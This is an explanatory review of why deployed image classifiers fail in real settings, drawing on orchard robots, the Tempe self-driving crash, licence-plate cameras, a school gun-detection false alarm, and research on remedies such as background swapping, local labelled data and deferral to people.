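Developers often choose a pretrained network by its accuracy on ImageNet. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also do better on practical datasets. They fine-tuned networks with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83% on six such datasets, which included pictures from camera traps and pictures of diseased cassava leaves. On several datasets, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. In some cases, varying the training pictures helped when a newer network did not.

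Later farm tests of newer and larger models gave mixed results. In the AgriPath tests, ConvNeXt-Tiny beat the older ResNet-50 by about five points on field pictures when both were trained on laboratory and field pictures. When trained only on laboratory pictures, both failed, with F1 scores of 6.3 and 4.3. Paul tried DINOv2, a general model trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Its average F1 on unfamiliar rice collections was 45.1, hardly better than the 43.6 of ordinary networks. Ye and colleagues found that size helped, with their larger CLIP model scoring 57.0% on PlantDoc and their smaller one 49.6%.

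These results suggest that a stronger starting model helps but can't replace pictures from the place where it will be used. They also show why ImageNet accuracy is a poor way to choose a model for a farm. Testing models on a few hundred labelled pictures from several of the farm's own fields would compare them more directly.

### A person in a robot's path

How a robot in an orchard should respond to a person depends on where the person is standing. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, Bell (2019) trained a classifier for a large driverless vehicle to distinguish people in its path from people outside it. Bell defined the path as the ground the robot could reach in a straight line without meeting an obstacle or crossing a line of trees. The same person in the same clothes could belong to either of two classes, depending on where they stood.

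| Class | Training pictures | Validation pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the robot's path | 5,010 | 2,504 | 2,504 |
| Person in view, but only outside the path | 5,531 | 2,765 | 2,765 |
| No person in view | 5,823 | 2,911 | 2,911 |

The pictures came from different orchards, cameras, seasons and times of day. The classifier was right on 99.4% of the 8,180 test pictures, making about 49 errors. Even if all of those errors had been on people outside the path, the classifier would have recognised more than 98% of such scenes.

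In a real orchard, the classifier detected a person outside the path in only two of 300 pictures. If it classified the others as empty, the robot would have had no warning that someone nearby might step in front of it. If it placed the people in the robot's path, the robot would have kept stopping unnecessarily.

Bell suggests that people outside the path may have looked too small, or that the training pictures did not match the conditions on the day. The first explanation can't be enough by itself, because people outside the path were presumably small in the test pictures too. The training and test sets may also have contained neighbouring frames from the same recordings, as in the tomato study. In that case, the classifier could have done well on the test by recognising scenes it had trained on.

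Bell next tried an object detector trained on 510 street photographs of pedestrians and 510 pictures without people. When the pictures without people also showed streets, the detector's average precision on orchard pictures was 18%. Using empty orchards instead raised this to 23% and seemed to stop the detector from mistaking kiwifruit trunks for people, but it then missed many of the people. The detector may have learned that orchards do not contain people, because every person in the training set stood in a street and every orchard was empty.

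Bell's later camera method separated recognising people from deciding when to raise an alarm. A network trained on 720 pictures marked which pixels belonged to people and which to open ground in front of the robot. Ordinary software then enlarged both areas slightly and raised an alarm if they overlapped. The method found 201 of 215 people in the path and raised four false alarms, for a sensitivity of 93% and a precision of 98%. To keep the robot further from people, an engineer can increase the enlargement instead of relabelling 16,000 pictures.

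A sensitivity of 93% still means missing about one person in 15. That figure also comes from labelled pictures, on which the first classifier scored 99.4% before it failed in the orchard. The most robust detector Bell tested used a laser scanner to detect reflections from high-visibility vests. Within four metres it found everyone wearing a vest and raised no false alarms, but it works only if people wear the vests. Bell's proposed safety system therefore combines cameras and laser scanners with bumpers and emergency stop buttons.

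## Errors recorded in deployed camera systems

Bell could count the orchard classifier's mistakes because Bell knew the right answer for all 300 pictures. Nobody checks most of what a deployed camera system records, and its errors become public mainly through accident investigations, audits, lawsuits and news reports. Accident investigations are usually the most informative because investigators can obtain a system's internal logs. A lawsuit gives one side's version of events, and a news story may depend on a single witness.

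### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lights, but no pedestrian crossing at that point. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, so the car was also a workplace. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

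The car's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that kind of object and from its earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

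| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
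| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them. Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like a vehicle or cyclist.

Uber's software also did not assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The designers had in effect built in the assumption that people cross at crossings. Uber's software used location but was programmed to make the wrong inference from it, whereas a helmet detector that flags people in the canteen ignores location altogether.

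The NTSB also blames this assumption for the software never labelling the woman a pedestrian. That link is less clear, because the assumption about crossings, as the report describes it, affected the predicted path and not the label. The software could also use a person's speed to predict a crossing anywhere, as long as it kept labelling the person a pedestrian. A stable, correct label might therefore have prevented the crash even with the faulty assumption.

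Radar supplied the first label in the investigators' timeline and lidar supplied the rest, so none came from a camera. In the car's forward-camera video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the road at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the recording suggests. The crash is good evidence of how unstable labels and a wrong assumption can combine, but it provides little evidence of how well an image classifier recognises someone pushing a bicycle.

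When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the employee during the delay. By the end of it, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limits, and in that case it was designed only to sound an alert and slow gradually. The employee, who had been looking down towards a mobile phone, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

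A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would still have left the car room to stop. At that moment the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact, and the software labelled the woman a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. From about 20 m/s (45 mph), the car would travel 26 metres in that time and slow to 15 m/s, then need another 16 metres to stop, or 42 metres in all. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres away, too close to stop.

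The NTSB names the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It does not list training data. Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks, but the software's rules did not account for this. The company's training course for test drivers used motorised dummies to imitate such pedestrians, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way.

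Uber later changed the software to predict a crossing anywhere, keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and brake without the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself. Because the new version differed in several ways, the result does not show which change would have been enough.

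### Cameras that watch drivers

The Tempe car also had a camera pointed at the employee. Uber managers occasionally reviewed such recordings, usually after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 test drivers breaking the rule against using phones, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the employee in the Tempe car. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate what share of all checks found one.

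After the crash, Uber installed an automated system made by Nauto. When a driver looks away from the road for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the video and decides whether to act. Uber told investigators that it used the system for coaching. The NTSB's description of the system includes no figures on false alarms.

Drivers sometimes have to look away from the road to do their job. At the time of the crash, Uber's test drivers had to log unusual events on a tablet, and the employee's phone lay in the console below it. A system that measured only gaze direction would have had trouble distinguishing a driver logging an event from one watching a phone. Uber later gave the logging to a second employee in the passenger seat, which removed one legitimate reason to look down. Delivery van drivers have other reasons to look away, such as checking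 a mirror or looking for a house number. If an employer deducts pay or issues warnings automatically, drivers can lose money for looking where the job requires.

### Licence plates in Roseville

Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts in which cameras made by Flock had identified a passing vehicle as stolen or used in a serious crime. The cameras had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts, or about 1,013, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). An error count with a known total is rare for a system in everyday use. Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. Both articles rely on reporting by Business Insider, which obtained the police records.

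Reading a licence plate is a form of image classification because the software must classify each character as a letter or digit. In Roseville, the software often confused similar characters. It read a 9 on one driver's plate as an 8 at least six times, and the misread number belonged to a stolen vehicle. Blur, trees and plate frames make such mistakes more likely. Flock's cameras also record a vehicle's colour, make and model, so comparing these with the stolen vehicle's description might have exposed some of the errors.

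The 71% covers only misread plates, so the precision of Roseville's alerts was at most 29%. Some of the other 414 or so alerts may also have been wrong, because a camera can read a plate correctly and match it to an outdated entry. An internal audit by the Los Angeles police found that officers had stopped 161 innocent people in two months, and TechSpot reports that outdated or inaccurate data from other jurisdictions was a main cause. If police recover a stolen car but nobody updates the list, a better camera will not prevent a false alert, because the car looks the same as it did when it was stolen.

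The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates the cameras photographed. Flock's cameras make some 20 billion scans a month across about 6,000 communities, an average of 3.3 million a month per community. If Roseville's cameras had scanned at that rate, 1,013 false alerts in two years would be about 13 per million scans. Roseville's actual traffic may be very different, and the cameras surely misread many more plates without raising an alert, because most misread numbers match nothing on the list. But the example shows that because so few passing cars are stolen, a system can be right about nearly every vehicle and still be wrong in most of its alerts, as in the loading-bay calculation.

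Flock attributes the errors to Roseville's unusual installation. The city asked for cameras that photograph vehicles only from behind, to avoid recording drivers' faces. Carscoops adds that the cameras were older models mounted higher and farther from traffic than Flock recommends. If Flock is right, the unfamiliar viewpoint may be a distribution shift, but a distant camera also records less detail, which training cannot restore. Neither article gives an error rate for Flock's standard installations, so it is unclear how much of the problem was specific to Roseville. Neither identifies the training images as the cause.

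The city says none of the misreadings led to a traffic stop or an arrest, because Roseville's officers must check each plate themselves before acting. California does not require this check. Roseville still uses the cameras and credits them with helping to solve crimes.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

At 7:04 pm on 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system sent an alert about a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The student had no gun and had been eating crisps with friends after football practice.

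Although the setting was a school, the system runs on ordinary fixed security cameras, and its maker, Omnilert, also markets its products to hospitals and businesses. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software searches the footage for objects that resemble firearms. Omnilert's staff review the detections that score above a threshold and pass some of them to the school.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, it found that the student was holding an unidentified item near the hip or pocket, at a slight angle and protruding slightly beyond the fingers. The inspector general concluded that the system had reacted to the movement, position and angle of the hand, and had not simply mistaken a blue crisp packet for a gun. Matthews adds that the item's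 reflectiveness contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the lighting on the packet and other problems with the image made it look like a gun.

These explanations suggest that the software may have learned to associate guns with a particular way of holding something. Real footage of guns in schools is scarce, so the software may have been trained on too few realistic examples. But neither the inspector general's reported findings nor Omnilert's explanation identifies the training data as the cause, and confirming this would require access to the model and its training images.

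The alert's later history is much better documented. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station |
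| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The software made the original mistake. Omnilert's reviewers failed to correct it, but the school system's reviewers did so within two minutes. Police came only because the principal reported an alert that was no longer active.

The inspector general found that the alert system made this mistake easier. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Viewing an alert this way on a phone could lead someone to overlook the later message cancelling it. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. But Baltimore County Public Schools says that its safety department decides whether to call the police and that other school staff receive alerts only for information. Investigators were told that administrators had been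 trained in person, but the school system supplied no attendance records to confirm it. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and holding training twice a year.

### How often the school alerts were wrong

The inspector general also reported on the system's performance since late 2023. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system required notifying the police. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the school system and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

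A lawsuit over the Kenwood incident describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this goes beyond the inspector general's finding, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A good replica may look the same as a real gun on camera, so a detector that flags a replica has arguably done all that the image allows. Whether to call the police depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether the gun is a prop for a school play.

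False alerts were rare relative to the amount of footage. The Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts in about two years. The school system says the network has more than 7,000 cameras, while the inspector general puts the number at 9,500. Even 7,000 alerts would average no more than one per camera over that time. The software must have been right about nearly all the footage, but almost none of its alerts called for a police response.

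According to the lawsuit, the software gave the Kenwood detection a 90% probability of being a gun. Unless scores that high are very unusual, they can't be reliable estimates of the chance that a gun is present. If they were, far more than 1% of the alerts would have required the police. Anyone who sees "90%" beside a picture of a teenager could easily take it as the chance that the teenager has a gun.

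The student is Black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour. The investigation found no bias because, according to The Banner, the software's design does not consider race or gender. That alone does not show that the software is unbiased, since a model that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. Comparing false alerts between groups of students would provide better evidence. The student's grandfather still believes that race played a part, and asks whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students.

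According to GovTech, Omnilert first said that the alert was a false positive but that the system had worked as designed. This is a reasonable defence if the design relies on people to filter out false alarms. But the quality of their review is then part of the product, and in this case the company's own reviewers let the mistake through.

### Claims in court

Four students sued in November 2026. *Omnilert Litigation*, a summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The students say that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that the schools lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order banning the county and its schools from using this or similar systems until there are proper procedures for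 checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

According to the complaint described in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, at least six police cars arrived and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The complaint says the officers made all four students kneel, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapons. It also says the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer more than ten minutes after the cancellation.

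Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, says the complaint contrasts its figure of more than 99% false positives with Omnilert's marketing, which promised that the system could tell guns from harmless objects such as phones and hand tools. An Omnilert spokesperson responded that the company was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the fear the students and their families had experienced. No court has tested the students' claims.

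Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun that its system allegedly missed. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. Matthews reports that a student injured in the attack sued in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit the system. A better classifier would not have helped if no camera had a clear view of the gun, and the allegations alone do not establish whether one did.

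The two lawsuits involve opposite errors. Omnilert could reduce false alarms such as the one at Kenwood by raising the score needed for an alert, but the system would then miss more real guns. It can reduce both kinds of error only with a better model, better camera views or more information about the situation.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, lists an alleged false alarm by Omnilert on 7 November 2025 at Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident. Officers searched the school and found no weapon. This is the weakest record here because it relies on one news report. If the report is accurate, the alerts requiring police in the inspector general's figures did not necessarily involve guns.

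### Errors that leave no record

Alerts leave a record that someone can check later, but missed events usually do not. In the helmet example with 1,000 people, an alert log would contain the 40 correct alarms and the 95 false ones, but not the ten violations that the system missed. An auditor could therefore calculate the system's precision but not its sensitivity.

Roseville's figures also don't show how many wanted vehicles the cameras missed. Suppose that all 414 alerts with correctly read plates involved vehicles that police wanted. The cameras' sensitivity would be 81% if they missed 100 other wanted vehicles and 9% if they missed 4,000, but the 1,427 alerts would be the same. Roseville's police noticed some missed vehicles and complained to Flock about them, and Carscoops reports that the company was working on tools to detect such misses automatically. The alleged miss at Antioch came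 to light because a shooting followed, but probably nobody finds out about a miss when a student carries a gun past a camera and takes it home again.

Vendors of camera systems seldom publish error rates from everyday use. The Roseville figures became public after journalists obtained police records, and the Baltimore County figures came out after a state investigation. Favourable claims are often just as hard to check. In the statement from Baltimore County Public Schools, a county councilman says officials shared examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the statement does not include the number of examples.

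Errors that become public are unusually dramatic. Staff in Baltimore County received thousands of alerts, and the one at Kenwood became national news because police handcuffed teenagers over a packet of crisps. If the principal had noticed the cancellation, the error would probably have remained an entry in a log. Workplace errors can stay hidden even when they harm someone. A driver who receives a warning because of a camera error may never see the footage, and any dispute may stay inside the company. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often a system fails, and an increase may only mean that more journalists are looking for them.

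To measure misses, an auditor has to check footage that produced no alert. This is fairly easy for licence plates, because almost every car has one. Someone can read a few thousand randomly chosen plates by eye and compare their readings with the software's. A random sample of school footage would contain almost no guns, so testers would have to carry replicas past the cameras, and would again be measuring the software's performance on staged scenes.

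## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce context-blindness by changing the training images, the model, its instructions and how people use its answers. They tested most of these remedies on composite, generated or staged pictures, so the gains may not carry over to workplace footage. Most of the remedies also address only one of the two failures, the reliance on surroundings that should not matter.

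### Swapping backgrounds automatically

If all the violation photographs in a training set have a studio backdrop, developers can break the link between backdrop and label by pasting the people onto other backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) describes a way to automate this. People first mark the object on a coarse grid in a few hundred pictures. A small network learns from those marks to separate object from background in the rest of the training set. Another program fills the hole each object leaves in its background. During training, software pastes each object, slightly resized, moved or rotated, onto a randomly chosen background and keeps the object's label.

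The main test was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of water or land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, after training with and without those 240 pictures.

| Training method | With the exceptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
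| Group DRO, which gives more weight to the worst combination | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR, which retrains the network's last layer on a balanced set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | About 93% | 92.2% |

Group DRO and DFR failed when no training pictures broke the usual pairing of object and background, because reweighting cannot add a missing combination. Background swapping created the missing combination from existing pictures. On generated pictures of vehicles, it raised the worst accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. It made no difference on the easiest of several tests with generated dog pictures, where the breeds already shared a background in some training pictures.

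All of these test pictures are composite or generated. Xiao and colleagues found that training with random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. The remedy helped only a little in ContextShift, probably because COCO already shows most objects in many settings, so there was no single misleading background to remove.

The method is unsuitable for the canteen problem because it assumes that the object alone determines the label. If software pastes a bareheaded worker into a canteen and keeps the label "violation", it teaches the classifier the wrong rule. Developers could instead set the label according to the place, but they would need to know where helmets are compulsory.

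### Adding labelled images from the site

Developers can also collect pictures where the system will be used. *WasteBench* (Bekhouche, Zidi and colleagues, 2026) measured how many they need. It combined six collections of waste pictures, three from conveyors at different sorting plants and the others showing litter, drone views and floating debris. A detector moved from one plant to another kept only 31% to 47% of its usual average precision, depending on the type of detector, even when it only had to find waste without naming the material.

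They then trained a small detector further on 10, 50 or 100 pictures from the new collection. The table shows its average precision as a share of that of the same kind of detector trained on the collection's full training set of 590 to 3,705 pictures.

| Starting point | Naming materials, 10 pictures | Naming materials, 100 pictures | Finding waste, 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the other waste collections | 43% | 78% | 85% |
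| Trained on everyday objects (COCO) | 23% | 77% | 93% |
| YOLOE, which accepts category names as text | 48% | 81% | 90% |

With no local pictures, the detector trained on the other waste collections averaged about 28% for naming materials and 52% for finding waste. Training on other kinds of waste clearly improved the naming of materials when 10 local pictures were available, but made almost no difference with 100.

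Besides the 100 labelled local pictures used for training, Bekhouche and colleagues used another 94 to 780 to choose the training settings and decide when to stop. The reference score from full training may be too low. On one conveyor, training on 100 local pictures gave a higher score than training on all 3,705, probably because the team had searched for good settings only in the trials with few pictures.

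Training on very few local images can make a model less accurate. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted a measuring model to images from a cheap handheld ultrasound probe. The model's average error was 17.06 mm without local training and significantly higher after training on two local images. The error was 15.69 mm with 16 images and 16.00 mm with 27, but no training set size gave a statistically significant improvement over the original model. Measuring a head is a different task from classifying an image, but the result is a reason to compare an adapted model with the original before replacing the original.

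Local pictures can address both failures because they show the site's own backgrounds and lighting, and their labels can follow the site's rules. Some of the gain in the waste trials probably came from labelling conventions, since two of the conveyor collections leave some visible waste unlabelled. For the canteen, the local pictures have to include bareheaded people at lunch, labelled as harmless. Pooled and generated fall videos likewise improve detection only in situations that somebody thought to include.

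### Judging the object and its surroundings separately

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to removing the background altogether. They argue that researchers too readily dismiss links between objects and backgrounds as harmful when surroundings often help recognition. Their method keeps both sources of information:

1. A detector draws boxes around possible objects without naming them, and gives each box a score w for how much its contents look like a complete object.
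2. A classifier names the contents of each box, with a confidence p. The software keeps the box with the highest w × p.
3. A classifier also names the whole picture, and the software multiplies its confidence by the highest w of any box.
4. The answer with the larger product wins.

The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt, an ordinary classifier trained only on whole pictures. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

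| Test pictures | Whole picture | Centre of the picture | Object only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Animals on common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

Cropping images to the centre alone gave most of the gain on rare backgrounds and nearly all of it on ObjectNet, so much of the improvement on ObjectNet may come from enlarging the object. Workers are rarely in the centre of a fixed camera's frame, so a workplace system would still need the detector.

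The objection about useful surroundings has some support. For SigLIP2, a vision-language model, using the object alone lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1% to 77.2%, and combining the object with its surroundings restored it to 82.4%. Surroundings matter even more for fungi, because many species grow only in particular places. A classifier trained on cropped fungi scored 45.0%, one trained on whole pictures scored 47.6%, and the two together scored 48.2%. But restoring the surroundings lowers accuracy when they are misleading. On generated pictures of dogs in unfamiliar settings, accuracy was 94.3% with the object alone and 83.0% with the surroundings added.

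This method mainly reduces reliance on irrelevant surroundings. In the canteen, the right answer depends on the head and the place together, but the method chooses between an answer from the crop and one from the whole picture. Bell's orchard system is closer to what the canteen requires, because it located people and open ground separately and then applied a rule to both.

### Unlearning false associations

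Developers can also train an existing vision-language model to stop inferring objects from the things that usually appear with them. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* compared several ways of doing this. In the method that did best on most tests, a language model first lists things that often accompany an object, such as water for a boat, and a detector then looks for them in each picture. Pictures of boats without water form the "retain" set, and pictures of water without boats form the "forget" set. The model is asked whether each picture contains a boat, and further training raises the probability of "yes" on the retain set and lowers it on the forget set.

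The forget penalty is proportional to log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the current probability of "yes", p₀ is the original model's probability and β sets how sharply the penalty changes. With β = 1, the logarithm starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.10 once "yes" is a tenth as likely as before. The pressure therefore weakens as the association disappears, which limits damage to the rest of the model.

The method reduced false reports from 61.2% to 21.4% on pictures with the object masked out, and from 64.8% to 22.5% on pictures where software had painted over it. This version had not trained on either kind of altered picture, so the improvement extended beyond its training format. On Waterbirds, a version of CLIP improved from 44.9% to 79.6% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, while its overall accuracy stayed at about 91%.

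LLaVA-1.6's sensitivity rose from 54.5% to 96.2% on POPE, a test that asks whether objects are present in ordinary photographs, so the model did not reduce false reports by answering "no" more often. In a sample of 4,000 POPE questions, 940 answers changed from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. POPE's photographs come from COCO, as do most of the pictures used for unlearning, so the gain may be smaller on other photographs. The paper gives two accuracies, 71.9% and 78.3%, for what appears to be the same model on another test.

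The few new errors mainly involved small, distant or partly hidden objects, which are common in worksite footage. Unlearning could still help with the most dangerous error on a building site, which is reporting a missing helmet as present because workers there usually wear one. It would not help the model determine where a helmet is unnecessary.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

A written rule addresses the second failure by supplying information that is missing from the picture. The order sheet improved tool identification in the same way.

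*General Hazard Detection* gave vision-language models a picture and a set of safety rules, and asked whether the scene complied with the rules, violated them or was outside their scope. The 3,006 pictures came from stock-photo sites, so many were probably staged. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's average results over traffic, building sites and warehouses. The first row is calculated from the labels of the whole collection.

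| Approach | Accuracy | F1, averaged over the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "Not Applicable" | 60% | 25 |
| Rules with a simple prompt | 46% | 43 |
| Rules with a prompt to check first whether they apply | 66% | 55 |
| Training on about 4,000 human labels per field | 88% | 81 |
| Training on 1,054 to 1,362 human labels per field, plus the model's own labels | 90% | 85 |

Having the model check whether a rule applies raised accuracy by 20 points without any training. The later gains came from training on the same kind of stock photos used in the test, so they are weak evidence of gains on other footage. The study did not test the same model without the rules, so it does not show how much the rules themselves helped.

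The researchers also removed clauses containing words such as "except" and "unless" from the legal texts to make the rules unambiguous. Those clauses often describe when a rule does not apply, so a site manager who wants to solve the canteen problem would have to restore them.

*Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* tested a system that used written rules to re-examine each image. One model described each frame, software retrieved relevant safety regulations, and a language model turned the regulations into two rules for a safe scene and two for an unsafe one. The first model then judged the frame again using those rules. The researchers staged hazards in a laboratory, such as unstable ladders and cables in water, and recorded 442 frames in three scenes of increasing difficulty.

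| Scene | Sensitivity, system with rules | Sensitivity, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92.2% | 87.2% |
| B | 85.9% | 81.7% |
| C | 78.6% | 76.2% |

The system used smaller models than GPT-4o, so its lead suggests that the rules or the second look helped. A fair test would compare the same models with and without them. False alarms remained common. Even in the easiest scene, the system flagged 16 of the 70 safe frames as unsafe. In one case it retrieved a correct rule about storing liquids but still reported a violation wrongly, because it had mistaken a water container for a paint can on a rolling stand.

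### Checking each alarm again

Sriram, Mokaria and Singh (2026), in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification*, tested repeated checking of a detector's alarms on real site footage. Their object detector flags anything it detects with at least 15% confidence, so that it misses few violations. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then reviews the video in three passes. The first pass receives only the video and produces an inspector's notes. The second receives the video and the detector's output, but not those notes. The third receives the notes from both earlier passes and the detector's output, and selects which alarms to keep.

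In the third pass, the model follows written instructions. If neither review mentions a detection, the model keeps it when the detector's confidence is at least 70% and drops it when the confidence is below 40%. If a review clearly describes a violation that the detector missed, the model reports it.

Precision was about 12% higher with three passes of the same model than with one, in a test on 12 videos of about 30 minutes each. The gains were largest for gloves and eye protection. Sriram and colleagues do not give the two precision figures, so it is unclear whether the 12% is a relative gain (for example, from 50% to 56%) or a gain in percentage points (from 50% to 62%).

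The three researchers judged the alarms themselves, on the same videos they had used to develop the system. They reviewed only the alarms it issued, so they did not measure how many real violations the extra passes discarded. The system requires a helmet, vest and gloves for every worker. The extra passes may prevent an alarm about gloves that a worker is wearing, but the system would still count a bareheaded worker at lunch as a violation.

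### Passing unsure cases to a person

A system can act on a classifier's answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person.

| Confidence in the answer | People, familiar site | Errors, familiar site | People, new site | Errors, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 800 | 8 | 700 | 70 |
| 80% to 95% | 150 | 18 | 200 | 50 |
| Below 80% | 50 | 20 | 100 | 45 |

At the familiar site, a threshold of 80% sends 5% of cases to a person and leaves 26 of the 46 errors uncorrected, if the person makes no mistakes. Raising the threshold to 95% sends 20% of cases and leaves eight errors. At the new site, the 95% threshold sends 30% of cases but leaves 70 errors, almost nine times as many as at the familiar site.

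Confidence can mislead on unfamiliar images because it compares the categories only with each other. With two categories, a classifier typically calculates it as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their scores. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. A strong shortcut can produce a large difference on a picture unlike anything in the training set. In an example from Janouskova and colleagues, CLIP labelled a picture of an apple "tennis ball" with 89% confidence. When given only the part showing the fruit, it labelled it "apple" with 99% confidence.

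This remedy works particularly poorly in the canteen. A bare head in good light is easy to recognise, so a classifier that has learned the bare-head rule will report a violation with high confidence and never pass the case to a person. To find such errors, people need to check a random sample of the confident answers too. In a sample of 100 from each site, they would expect to find about one error at the familiar site and ten at the new one.

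*General Hazard Detection* used deferral to choose which training examples people should label. The model passed an example to a person when its confidence was low or two prompts gave different answers. For traffic pictures, people labelled 863 of the first 1,500 examples but only 38 of the last 1,000. The final accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 89.6% when people labelled everything. This saved a lot of work on stock photographs, but the study did not test how well the same signals identify errors on a new site.

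### Keeping whole sites out of training

Researchers cannot properly judge any of these remedies if the test images are too similar to the training images. Suppose fixed cameras record events in bursts of ten nearly identical frames. A classifier recognises 70% of events at new sites and 85% of new events at familiar cameras, where the background appeared in its training images. It also correctly classifies any frame that has a near-copy in its training set.

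If frames come in bursts of ten near-copies and software puts each frame in the test set with a probability of 20%, the chance that all nine near-copies of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every test frame therefore has a near-copy in the training set, and the classifier scores about 100%. Keeping all the frames of a burst in the same set lowers the score to 85%. Only a test on sites that supplied no training images gives the 70% that a new customer would get.

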